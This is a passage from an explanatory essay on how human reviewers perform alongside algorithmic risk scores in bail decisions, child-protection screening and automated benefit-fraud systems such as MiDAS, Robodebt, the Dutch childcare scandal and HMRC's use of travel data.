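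Angelova and colleagues also calculate that releasing everyone would lower the misconduct rate among released defendants and yield about $58 million a year in recovered earnings and government benefits. But because more people would be released, the study's figures imply that incidents would rise from about 13 to about 15 for every 100 people who come before the court. The city might reasonably accept that increase in exchange for emptying its jail of people awaiting trial, but the decision depends on how much harm it attaches to jailing people and can't be settled by estimating the judges' skill.

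### The judges who did better

The other 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm. The data offer only suggestive evidence of why, but they rule out some obvious explanations. The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They did not differ in years of experience, sex, race, politics or legal training. Only a background in police work set the groups apart, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

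The better judges seem to have differed from the others in how they used facts that the score leaves out. Angelova and colleagues trained a second algorithm to predict each group's decisions from only the facts that the original score uses, so it imitated the judges without their additional information. The better judges outperformed their imitation, so the additional information must have helped them. The other judges did worse than theirs, so they would have made better decisions by ignoring that information.

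When Angelova and colleagues surveyed the judges on what they considered before requiring money bail, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The court records show that the weaker judges paid too much attention to an out-of-state address and too little to warnings noted by pretrial officers. They also overreacted after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while awaiting trial. They then jailed more low-risk people, and misconduct did not fall.

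Money bail complicates the comparison, because the study counts a defendant as detained if he could not pay. When a judge sets bail without asking what the defendant can afford, his detention depends partly on his finances, and some of what looks like poor prediction may come from this. The weaker judges did use money bail more often, and did worse when they used it.

### A randomised trial in Dane County

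Every judge in the mid-Atlantic city saw the score in every case, so the study could not show how they would have decided without it. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, compared decisions made with and without a score. At first hearings there, a judicial officer called a commissioner decided whether to require cash bail or to release the defendant on a signature bond, which requires no money. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab made the PSA scores available to the commissioner, prosecution and defence in a randomly chosen half of these hearings.

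The earliest analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), found that the scores had little overall effect on decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) then used a slightly updated set of 1,891 first-arrest cases to test whether the scores improved decisions. The paper presents its results as an illustration of a new method on interim data, not as the trial's final findings.

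Their data reveal another weakness of the override rate, which is that it does not measure how much the recommendation changed the judge's decisions. When the judge saw the algorithm's recommendation, the decision differed from it in 24.5% of cases. In the other half of the trial, where the judge saw no recommendation, the decision still differed from what the algorithm would have recommended in 30.1% of cases. Showing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by less than 6 percentage points. The judge would have made most of the apparent overrides, and most of the apparently compliant decisions, without it. Without a comparison group of this kind, an agency cannot tell a reviewer who deferred to the algorithm from one who happened to agree with it.

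Ben-Michael and colleagues judge the decisions by counting two kinds of error. A release is wrong if the person then misses court or is arrested again, and cash bail is wrong if the person would have behaved well on a signature bond. The second kind raises the problem of unseen outcomes again, because nobody knows how people given cash bail would have behaved without it.

Random assignment solves part of the problem, because both halves of the trial should contain about the same proportion of people who would have behaved well on a signature bond. Suppose the judge gives signature bonds to 600 such people per 1,000 cases without the score, and to 620 with it. Then 20 fewer people per 1,000 cases face needless bail when the judge has the score. This is true whatever the total number of such people, so nobody has to guess how those who didn't get signature bonds would have behaved.

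The judge made about as many errors with the score as without it, and the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers found no sign that seeing the recommendations made the judge better at overriding the wrong ones.

The algorithm would also have done worse on its own. Because the PSA alone decided no defendant's case in the trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for its error rate. Even so, the algorithm would clearly have imposed needless cash bail more often than the judge did, especially on non-white defendants. They ran the same test on Llama 3, a general-purpose language model from Meta, by giving it the facts that the PSA uses, and its decisions were also harsher than the judge's.

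Whether one prefers the judge or the algorithm depends on how bad each error is. Ben-Michael and colleagues give a wrong release a cost of 1 and needless bail a cost of *w*, so that the total cost is:

wrong releases + *w* × needless bail decisions

For arrests for violent crime, the judge was clearly preferable once *w* reached 0.35, the point at which a wrong release is considered nearly three times as bad as needless bail. For missed court dates, *w* had to reach 1.63. Below these values the results were inconclusive, and the algorithm was not clearly better at any value between 0.01 and 100.

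The trial's final results, which Griffin and colleagues summarised in 2024, show a slightly larger effect on decisions but still none on outcomes. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for a new arrest, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner had the scores, against 58% when the commissioner did not. Bail of $500 or less made up most of the difference. Among all defendants, 28% of those whose commissioner had the scores were later accused of new crimes, against 27% of those whose commissioner did not. Days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

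Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may not have predicted risk well in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores. Cash bail may also have made little difference to behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would have misbehaved on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If so, even perfect predictions would have done little good.

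In December 2019, before these findings were available, Clark-Bernhardt announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that from January 2020 the county would print the scores for all eligible defendants in custody.

### Why the two studies point different ways

In the mid-Atlantic city, the algorithm would have outperformed nine judges in ten. In Dane County, the judge outperformed the algorithm.

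| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 37,855 | 1,891 (interim data) |
| Who had the score | Every judge, in every case | The judge, in a random half of cases |
| Decision studied | Release or detention | Signature bond or cash bail |
| How strict the algorithm was in the comparison | As strict as each judge | As strict as its designers and the county had made it |
| How the study handled unseen outcomes | Estimated them from judges who released more people | Calculated the range in which the algorithm's errors must lie |

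Much of the conflict probably comes from how strict the algorithm was in each comparison. In Dane County it recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in 25%. A stricter decision-maker will usually impose more needless bail, even if it ranks defendants equally well. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference by making the algorithm exactly as strict as each judge. The PSA might have done better in Dane County with a higher cut-off, but the trial did not test one. A judge can therefore be worse than an algorithm at ranking defendants and still make better decisions than the algorithm recommends, if its cut-off is too low.

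The scores also differed in how well they predicted risk. The mid-Atlantic city had built its tool from its own cases and updated it several times. Among the people its judges released, those with a recommendation to detain were 14.8 percentage points more likely to miss court or be arrested again than those with a recommendation to release. The PSA was developed outside Dane County and separated high-risk people from low-risk ones poorly there, which made it easier to outperform.

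Ben-Michael and colleagues used random assignment, but they had far fewer cases than Angelova and colleagues and did not compare individual decision-makers. If a tenth of Dane County's commissioners had been unusually good at overriding the score, the averages would not have shown it. Angelova and colleagues could look for such people, but they had to estimate how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

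The studies do agree that combining a judge with a score did not produce the gains people hoped for. In the city, most judges made the algorithm's choices worse, and the Dane County judge decided no better with the algorithm than without it. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms in criminal courts, likewise concludes that these tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

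### Finding the good reviewers

The judges in the mid-Atlantic city had much of what critics of token oversight ask for. They knew which facts went into the score, saw information it left out, and could override it for any reason. Most of them still did worse than the algorithm, so giving officials real power to disagree does not ensure that their disagreement will help the people whose cases they decide.

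But abolishing judges' discretion would also prevent the better judges from improving on the algorithm. Their advantage does not look like luck. When Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, judges who did well in one half tended to do well in the other, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise. The better judges also tended to produce smaller racial disparities among defendants who posed the same risk.

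Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to consider what a defendant can afford before setting bail and, if that fails, finding ways to constrain the weakest judges. To constrain them, a court would need to know who they are. It cannot tell from override rates, because good and bad judges override about equally often. Even with more than three years of cases, the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify the weakest ones reliably.

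## Child-protection screening in Allegheny County: workers who caught errors

In August 2016, the child-welfare office that covers Pittsburgh and its suburbs began showing staff risk scores for families reported to it. A software fault made some of the early scores wrong. Nobody noticed the fault at first, but staff followed the wrong scores less often than the right ones. Few government systems offer such direct evidence that people can catch an algorithm's errors. A randomised trial in Colorado also suggests that a similar score helped social workers protect children.

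### From a phone call to an investigation

Teachers, doctors, police officers, relatives and neighbours in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, report children they are worried about. State staff first sort the reports. The county must investigate any report that alleges abuse as state law defines it. Most reports allege neglect or another risk instead. For these, a county screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor reviews the recommendation. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, count nearly 80,000 such reports between 2010 and 2019, of which the county investigated 44%.

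If the screener decides against an investigation, a child may remain in danger. If she approves one, an investigator visits the home and may question teachers and relatives. In severe cases, a court removes the child.

Before 2016, screeners could already look up families in a large county database, which included records of earlier reports, foster care and arrests. But the county gave little guidance on how to weigh these records and could not tell whether a screener had looked at them. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool condenses the records into a score from 1 to 20. The screener runs the tool after reviewing the allegation and the family's history. It scores every child in the home but displays only the highest score.

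The score predicts whether a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. On its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county describes this as the likelihood of "harm". These differ because many harmed children never come before a judge, and a judge may remove a child who would have been safe at home. The tool's original version also predicted whether somebody would report the child again, and displayed the higher of the two scores.

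For most families, the screener sees the risk score and makes her own recommendation. If the score is above 17 and the household includes a child aged 16 or under, the screen shows a "High Risk Protocol" notice instead of the score, and the default is to investigate. The screener can recommend against investigating, but a supervisor must approve. If the score is below 11 and the household has no child under 12, the screen shows a "Low Risk Protocol" notice, which recommends against an investigation. The screener can override this notice without a supervisor's approval, so overriding the tool is easier when the screener wants to investigate. The county has changed the cut-offs over time.

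In a July 2026 article, Rittenhouse and colleagues describe version 3 of the tool as the most recent. The county had introduced that version by July 2019. The county still presents the tool as part of its screening process, but its web page doesn't give a version number.

### How workers responded to wrong scores

The fault occurred when the tool retrieved a family's records. Some database queries wrongly returned zero, so a parent with a long history in the system could appear to have none. The county later fixed the problem and let researchers study it. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores the tool should have displayed up to December 2017. They excluded reports the county was legally required to investigate and families already under investigation, leaving 11,802 reports.

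The fault created a natural experiment, an accidental comparison that a researcher might otherwise have had to arrange. Suppose two families are both shown with a score of 12. The first family's score is correct, but the second's should have been 17 because the tool missed several earlier reports. A screener who relies only on the score will treat the two families alike, while one who reads the records or listens closely to the caller may treat them differently.

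Screeners did treat them differently, particularly when the displayed score was too low.

| What the screen showed | What it should have shown | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 | A higher score | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | The same or a lower score | Around 30% |
| High-risk flag (all cases) | Usually the same | 66% |
| High-risk flag | No flag | 57% |

Among families who should have been flagged as high-risk, the county investigated about the same proportion regardless of what the screen showed, even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low.

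Screeners were less successful at catching errors when the score was too high, so families with overstated scores had weaker protection than children with understated ones. In most score ranges, screeners investigated families with overstated scores about as often as families with correct ones. They resisted overstated scores only at the top of the scale, where disagreeing required a supervisor's approval. Even there, the county investigated 57% of the families the tool had flagged by mistake. Some of those families may have needed an investigation for other reasons, so the 57% is not an error rate.

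De-Arteaga and colleagues treat a score as right if it is what the model would have produced from correct data. Their comparison can therefore show that screeners compensated for bad data, but not that screeners could detect a mistake in the model itself. If the model exaggerated the danger in every family with an old arrest record, the recalculated scores would contain the same exaggeration. Some scores also changed because information about a case, such as who the alleged perpetrator was, had changed by the time of the recalculation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this mattered less than the faulty queries.

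The investigators' later decisions provide a separate check on the screeners' judgment. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, against 15% of the rest. This suggests that the screeners had picked out families with real problems. But the investigators' decisions are not ground truth either, because investigators may have reacted to the same long family history that persuaded the screener, and nobody knows what they would have found in the homes they never visited.

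A change in the share of investigations that lead to a new case is weak evidence about the quality of screening, because county policy also affects that share. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that it rose from 18% to 21% after the county introduced the tool. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), which summarises work by two Stanford researchers on a later period, reports a fall of 8 percentage points. It attributes the fall to other changes in the county's practice, since case openings fell by a similar proportion after abuse reports, which the county investigates whatever the score.

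### The pull of the score

The tool still changed the behaviour of the screeners who resisted wrong scores. The county investigated about 45% of families both before and after adopting the tool, but afterwards it investigated more of those with high scores and fewer of those with low ones. Among families who would have qualified for the high-risk flag, the investigation rate rose from 58% to 71%.

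*Automating Inequality* (2018), by the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, gives a more worrying account of the same office, in which screeners adjusted their own assessments towards the score. The figures do not rule this out. The rise from 58% to 71% could mean that the tool alerted screeners to dangers they had been missing, or that they gave up sound judgements because the score differed. The fault shows only that screeners did not always defer to the tool, and they did not investigate a third of the families it flagged.

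If screeners investigated high-risk families at about the same rate whatever the screen showed, it is unclear why that rate rose so sharply when the tool arrived. Large errors in the score were uncommon, so chance may explain part of the discrepancy. Having to run the tool may also have made screeners pay more attention to family histories, whatever the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test this, but the later trial in Colorado produced some evidence for a similar effect.

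### Race, the workers and the default

About half of the county's neglect reports involve a Black child, though 13.5% of its population is Black. Whether screeners reduce or widen this disparity depends on what they are compared with.

Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared the screeners' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), they found that the tool's decisions would have been racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding them. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never designed the tool to operate without people. The comparison is still the right one for assessing what screeners contribute, though the objection is a good reason not to use it to judge whether the county should have adopted the tool.

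Rittenhouse and colleagues compared the county's decisions before and after it introduced the tool. Before the tool, the county was 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child. The gap was still 6 points after they controlled for the risk score. The tool reduced the overall gap by about 3.3 points. It also reduced the gap in removals from home within three months by 1.7 points, or about half.

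These estimates assume that the gap would have stayed on its earlier course without the tool, and the trends before 2016 are consistent with that. For removals, Rittenhouse and colleagues got similar results when they used abuse reports, which the tool does not affect, as a comparison group. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped develop the tool, so confirmation from others would be useful. The county's evaluation found a change in the same direction, but it is weak confirmation because its estimate of the change in the investigation gap was not statistically significant and it could not separate the tool's effect from those of other policy changes.

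The two comparisons are compatible, because screeners using the tool could produce a smaller racial gap than either the tool alone or screeners without it. But the results suggest different things about human discretion. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, overrides made decisions fairer, while the improvement Rittenhouse and colleagues found came mainly among high-risk reports, where the tool set a default and made disagreement harder. Screeners also differed less from one another after they began using the tool.

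The default may have narrowed the gap partly by increasing investigations of white families. In De-Arteaga and colleagues' data, investigation rates rose after the tool arrived for both Black and white children who qualified for the high-risk flag, but slightly more for white children. Whether the added investigations were good for white families depends on how many were necessary. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that missed cases and needless investigations both fell for Black and white children, but they identify these errors by whether the child was later removed from home, which is itself a decision by the child-protection system.

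### A trial in Colorado

Most of the Allegheny evidence compares decisions with other decisions. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, used hospital records instead. From November 2020 to March 2022, they ran a randomised trial covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county, with a tool from the same group of developers. They assigned each household to have its scores either available or hidden, and kept that assignment for any later reports about the household.

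The Colorado score also runs from 1 to 20 and predicts removal from home within two years. A score of 1 means a probability below 0.5%, 15 means 14% and 20 means 48%. But the tool makes no recommendation and sets no default. Nearly all of its information comes from records that workers could look up, mostly on the family's past contact with child protection. The tool does not use the allegation that prompted the call.

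Teams of about five social workers discuss the reports on weekday mornings. During the trial, they heard the full account of the call before one of them, usually the supervisor, checked for a score. They had to decide unanimously what to do. They did not have to use the score, but their notes show that they recorded it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

Children whose teams could see the score had fewer later hospital admissions for injuries, about 13 per 100 children compared with 17, a reduction of 21%. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time, so the result narrowly misses the usual 5% standard. The 21% figure comes from the February 2026 version. An earlier abstract by Grimon and Mills gave a reduction of 29% for the same number of children.

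The researchers' main measure combines injuries with five other kinds of hospital visit associated with abuse or neglect, such as avoidable emergency visits and exposure to drugs. It fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is statistically significant at the 5% level. For comparison, children who went into foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations worse on this measure than those who did not. The researchers chose the six components in advance, but not how to combine them. Other methods of combining them gave similar results, though the result for a simple count of visits was only marginally significant.

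Hospital records do not depend on what the child-protection agency decided about a family, though they include many accidental injuries and miss abused children who never see a doctor. Confirmed maltreatment diagnoses were too rare for the trial to detect a change. The trial did not detect a change in new reports or removals either, but it was too small to rule out even a large effect on removals.

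### What the Colorado teams did with the score

The teams investigated almost the same proportion of families at each score with the tool as without it, and they did not investigate more families overall. In an override log, it would look as if they had ignored the tool.

Grimon and Mills tested whether the teams with scores had nevertheless chosen better by looking at the children whom teams decided not to investigate. Because assignment was random, if these children later came to less harm when the team had scores, the teams with scores were probably better at finding the children who needed a visit. Harm was lower by 0.06 standard deviations, but this difference also fell just short of statistical significance at the 5% level. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the score, compared with 6% otherwise.

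The notes from the meetings suggest a possible explanation. Teams with access to the score were somewhat more likely to mention siblings and custody. They were also more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", which suggests they were comparing the current allegation with the family's past. Grimon and Mills think the score summarised the family's history, so teams could pay more attention to what had changed. For example, a family might have a high score, but another visit would add little if the agency had visited a few months earlier. The researchers cannot rule out that the score only reminded people to think about family history and that the number itself hardly mattered.

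The results on differences between groups are less certain. Harm fell more among Black, Hispanic and low-income children and among girls, with estimated reductions of 50% to 80% in the gaps between groups, but none of these reductions is statistically distinguishable from zero. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint result because of a software error that Grimon and Mills have since corrected. They found that, without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-risk Black children than other children with similar scores, and that this gap nearly disappeared when the score was available. However, the trial included only 170 Black children, so this finding depends on comparisons between very small groups.

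The trial did not test whether the county would have done even better by following the score automatically, because state law requires investigations that the score would sometimes miss. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Their estimate favours the algorithm because it assumes that the other children whom workers investigated would have been no worse off without a visit. The teams with scores still did slightly better under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, but the difference was within the margin of error. Following the algorithm would also have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income families. Grimon and Mills conclude that people and the algorithm together outperform either alone, which the evidence supports better for fairness in investigations than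 for children's health.

A newer trial produced a different pattern. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised whether supervisors in Northampton County saw a risk score for 4,752 children. When supervisors saw the score, children at the highest predicted risk received more foster care and services, while little changed for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened. Fewer reports may mean less maltreatment, but reports may also have fallen because children in foster care no longer live with parents whom a neighbour or teacher might report. Together, the two trials suggest that officials can use a score well in more than one way.

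### What made correction possible

None of these studies varied the conditions under which people worked, so it is not certain why review went better here than in many other places. The most convincing explanation is that Allegheny's screeners had information that didn't come from the tool. They had the report of the call and could open the original records, which were intact even though the fault had corrupted what the tool retrieved. A screener with only the score would have had no way to notice the fault.

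In Colorado, the teams knew about the current allegation and knew that the tool had no data on it. Grimon and Mills suggest that designers might deliberately withhold some information from an algorithm so that officials clearly know more in some area. This could make the algorithm less accurate, and the trial did not compare the tool with a version that had more data. Extra information isn't enough by itself, since most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city also had some and made worse decisions with it. The screeners may have had an easier task because they could check whether a family had a history, whereas the judges had to work out what an out-of-state address or a drug problem implied.

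Having time probably helped too. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention that screeners had time to inspect the records, though Rittenhouse and colleagues say screeners might not manage to review them in detail. In Colorado, the health benefits came almost entirely from complex cases, including the quarter or so that teams discussed for 15 minutes or more. That doesn't prove that longer discussions cause better decisions, because the teams chose which cases to discuss at length, but a team limited to five minutes per case could not have made that choice.

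The role of a second person is harder to assess. In Allegheny, a supervisor could catch a screener's bad override, but requiring her approval also made good overrides harder. Screeners and supervisors still overrode a third of the high-risk flags. In Colorado, workers shared responsibility for every decision, whether or not it matched the score. Some disparities in investigations shrank more when larger teams used the tool, but team sizes were not randomly assigned.

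The Colorado workers also had a professional standard that did not depend on the score. In one example from their training, a caller clearly alleges sexual abuse of a child with no history. The score would probably be low, but state law requires an investigation. In the opposite example, a family with a long history gets a high score, but the team should not investigate because the new allegation would not amount to abuse or neglect even if true. Managers encouraged workers to consult the tool, but nobody faced professional consequences for ignoring it.

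Many of Allegheny's screeners had also learned to read the records before the tool existed, and an agency cannot easily preserve that experience. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. Bainbridge had the same worry about plant operators. The data on the fault end in 2017, about 16 months after the tool arrived. Many of today's screeners have probably never done the job without a score, and the later studies of Allegheny do not test whether they would notice a wrong one.

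## Benefit fraud and debt systems: officials who could not check the accusation

Allegheny's screeners noticed wrong scores because they could open the family records behind them. Officials handling suspected benefit fraud often start from a mismatch between two databases, neither of which records the fact that matters, such as which weeks a woman worked or whether a family boarded its flight. The claimant usually knows, but agencies in Michigan, the Netherlands, Australia and the United Kingdom stopped payments or demanded money back before hearing the claimant's side. Where officials took part, they often had little to check the accusation against.

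### Michigan: from a wage record to a fraud finding

In March 2011, Michigan's governor signed a bill that cut unemployment benefits from 26 weeks to 20 and set aside money for fraud-detection software. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* reports that the state's unemployment agency then hired three companies to build the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. From October 2013 to August 2015, MiDAS could accuse a person of fraud, rule against them and set the penalty without any official looking at the case. Government Technology reports that MiDAS also reviewed old claims, some from 2007.

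Many accusations came from averaging wages. Employers reported a worker's wages for the whole quarter, but her benefits depended on what she earned each week, so the agency spread the quarter's wages evenly over its weeks. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses her job, and truthfully reports no earnings for the eight weeks in which she claims benefits. Averaged over 13 weeks, her wages come to $500 a week, so she appears to have hidden $500 in each of those eight weeks.

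MiDAS then sent claimants a multiple-choice questionnaire, according to a federal appeals court's opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a lawsuit by people the system had accused. The court relied on their allegations because the case had not gone to trial. One question was whether the claimant had intentionally given false information. Claimants had ten days to answer, but the form often went to an online account that they had no reason to open once their benefits had ended. If they didn't reply, the system found that they had committed fraud.

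She then owed the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. The state could take the money from her wages and tax refunds. Even a claimant who read the letters might not learn what she was accused of. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that state auditors had concluded the agency needed to explain its accusations better.

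### What the investigators added

MiDAS handled some cases alone and opened others before referring them to an investigator, so Michigan is one of the few places where fully automated decisions can be compared with those involving a person. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published the results of its own review in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

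| | Computer alone | Computer, then an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share the agency reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Approximate number reversed | 34,200 | 9,900 |

People still cite a figure of 93% for the automated findings. It comes from the first batch of 22,427 cases, which the Associated Press (2017) reported before the review was finished.

A reversal did not always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. The agency says that in most reversed cases, people had received too much but had not intended to cheat. The original fraud finding was still wrong, because fraud requires intent, and a missed questionnaire is poor evidence of intent.

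Nobody assigned the cases at random, so the figures do not establish that investigators halved the error rate. The cases that reached an investigator may have differed from the start. For example, claimants may have replied more often in those cases, which would have given the investigators better evidence. The figures could also understate what the investigators contributed, because the agency reviewed only cases that had ended in a fraud penalty. If an investigator dropped the accusation against a flagged claimant, the review did not include that case.

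About halfway through its review of the cases with staff involvement, the agency reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that it had reversed 6,872 of 14,454 findings. In 72% of those reversals, the original finding had been based on averaged quarterly wages, a practice the US Department of Labor later disallowed. An investigator who followed the agency's method would have reached the same wrong answer as the computer. Reversals for all other reasons made up only about 13% of the cases reviewed.

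An investigator who doubted the average would have needed a weekly breakdown from the employer. When the agency later reviewed the cases, it found these breakdowns hard to get, and it reversed the finding if the employer did not supply one. In the original process, the missing information had counted against the claimant. Another 15% of the reversals came after the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, so in some cases a successful phone call at the start might have prevented the finding.

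Since August 2015, the agency has required trained staff to make every fraud finding, but in 2021 a lawyer for claimants told Bridge Michigan that people still called him every day with the same kinds of problems as before. Those calls cannot show how common the errors were, but requiring staff to make the findings did not by itself give them better wage data.

Australia made a similar calculation on a larger scale and removed most of the human checking. Its Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, divided people's annual income, as recorded by the tax office, evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported while on benefits. Officials had previously investigated such discrepancies, for instance by asking employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from years before, and the government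 used the average if they could not. It raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. A Royal Commission reported in 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal. Restoring the officials would have helped only if they had again sought the pay records, because approving the average would have led to the same unlawful debt.

### The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal

In the Netherlands, an official did review the files that the software selected. The tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance, based on what parents expect to earn and how much care they expect to use, and settles the account later. Parents pay part of the cost themselves. Small discrepancies are routine under this arrangement.

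From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a statistical model to score benefit applications by their risk of error or fraud, and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official for manual review. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Single mothers were also more likely to get a high score. Amnesty International, which investigated the model in 2021, found that the official received no information about why an application had scored highly.

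So she could not compare the score with the facts behind it, as the Allegheny screeners did. She could ask the parents for contracts, invoices and bank statements, and look for something wrong. Anyone who searches a family's childcare paperwork will often find a missing signature or an hour that doesn't match, whether or not there was good reason to flag that family. The review could easily have seemed to confirm the score without testing it.

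If she found that the parents could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the family could lose the entire benefit, because the authority interpreted the law as giving such parents no right to any of it. For example, if childcare cost €10,000 for the year, the benefit covered €9,000, and the parents could document only €800 of their €1,000 share, they would owe the full €9,000 because of the missing €200.

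An official who thought this absurd had no accepted way to reduce the sum. The country's highest administrative court upheld the rule for years, then reversed itself in October 2019 and held that the authority could take proportionality into account. By that reading, the statute had always allowed this discretion, but an official who tried to use it before the ruling would have been acting against both her employer and the case law.

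The model caused only part of the scandal. In one of the cases that exposed it, investigators suspected a childminding agency and stopped the benefits of several hundred parents who used the agency, without first establishing what each parent had done. The investigators had plenty of discretion but used it against the parents as a group, and a better explanation of a risk score would not have restrained them.

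Thousands of families ended up with debts they could not pay, and in some cases the authorities later took children into care. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

### An accusation that other agencies can reuse

The Dutch tax authority also kept a list of suspected fraudsters, with data on about 270,000 people. It shared some of that information with other public bodies, and an accusation is much harder to withdraw once they have it.

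Peeters had identified this problem before the government fell. *The agency of algorithms* draws on his research with Widlak into Dutch registries, where one organisation holds the data and another makes the decision. The first may not know which decisions rely on its records, and the second may not know where those records came from or how reliable they are. Peeters and Widlak also found that the organisations holding data came under pressure to act as enforcers, because the agencies that paid out money had a financial interest in records free of fraud.

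For example, an official at a municipal debt office might see that a resident is recorded as a suspected fraudster and refuse him a repayment plan. She didn't make the entry, cannot see the evidence for it and has no authority to delete it. The tax official who could delete it does not know that the debt office has used it, and a copy may remain in the debt office's files even after he deletes it. Both officials may have followed the rules. The resident has to discover that the entry exists, persuade the tax authority that it is wrong, and then contact every office that relied on it.

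Peeters and Widlak later studied the childcare scandal, and in 2023 they described an "infrastructure-level bureaucracy", which extends Bovens and Zouridis's sequence by one step. In a system-level bureaucracy, a citizen with a complaint can at least identify the agency. In an infrastructure-level bureaucracy, the outcome depends on links between many agencies' databases, so there may be no single designer to complain to and no single official who can correct the record.

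Being unable to check an accusation is a different problem from automation bias, because even distrusting the record entirely would not help an official correct it.

### British families and the flights they did not take

The British tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. People who move abroad usually lose it, but HMRC relies on them to report the move and may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. In 2024 HMRC tried a new way to find claimants who had left. The Home Office, the interior ministry, compared a random sample of 200,000 claimants with passenger data from airlines and told HMRC which 4,262 appeared to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks.

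The Home Office warned that the data could not establish where anyone lived. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains that airlines collect the information before departure, so a family that cancels a holiday can still be recorded as having left. The comparison also covered only flights, so people who flew out and returned by ferry or train could appear to have stayed abroad.

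In the pilot, experienced staff therefore looked for evidence of a British job in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages and deduct income tax. This took some judgement, because a payment might be a pension or come from an international employer. The check cleared 527 people, and simpler checks, such as whether the claimant had died, removed another 79. HMRC immediately suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked them to prove they lived in the country. It eventually found 61% of them ineligible, a higher rate than in its other Child Benefit checks. But even with the PAYE check, HMRC had stopped payments to about 1,400 entitled families.

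The full programme began in August 2025 without that check at the start. HMRC had planned to use staff who had investigated tax credits, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary workers instead. It considered the PAYE check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process, after the suspension. In November, a minister gave UK Parliament (2025) an explanation more favourable to HMRC, saying it had left out the check to streamline the process.

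The search period also grew from 12 months to five years. HMRC had not planned this and noticed only after the programme had started. The longer period included families whose time abroad had ended long before, in some cases before the child was born.

HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making and that a member of staff made each suspension by hand, following guidance and considering circumstances such as a request for more time. If that is right, there was a human in the loop in every case. But the temporary worker was working from a travel record that its supplier regarded as inconclusive, and HMRC had removed the main check that could have contradicted it. In the week beginning 20 October, staff opened 5,240 new enquiries.

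### What the missing check would have caught

HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 claimants before it stopped opening new cases at the end of October. Its chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), gave parliament's Treasury Committee the latest figures in September.

| Position on 27 July 2026 | Approximate number of claimants |
|---|---|
| Eligible for Child Benefit | 14,400 |
| Ineligible | 9,300 |
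| Enquiry still open | 100 |

Six in ten of the people whose payments HMRC had suspended were entitled to them. In Northern Ireland the figure was nine in ten (744 of 826). Someone who flies out of Belfast and returns through Dublin crosses the land border by car or bus, so the passenger data contain no return flight to the United Kingdom.

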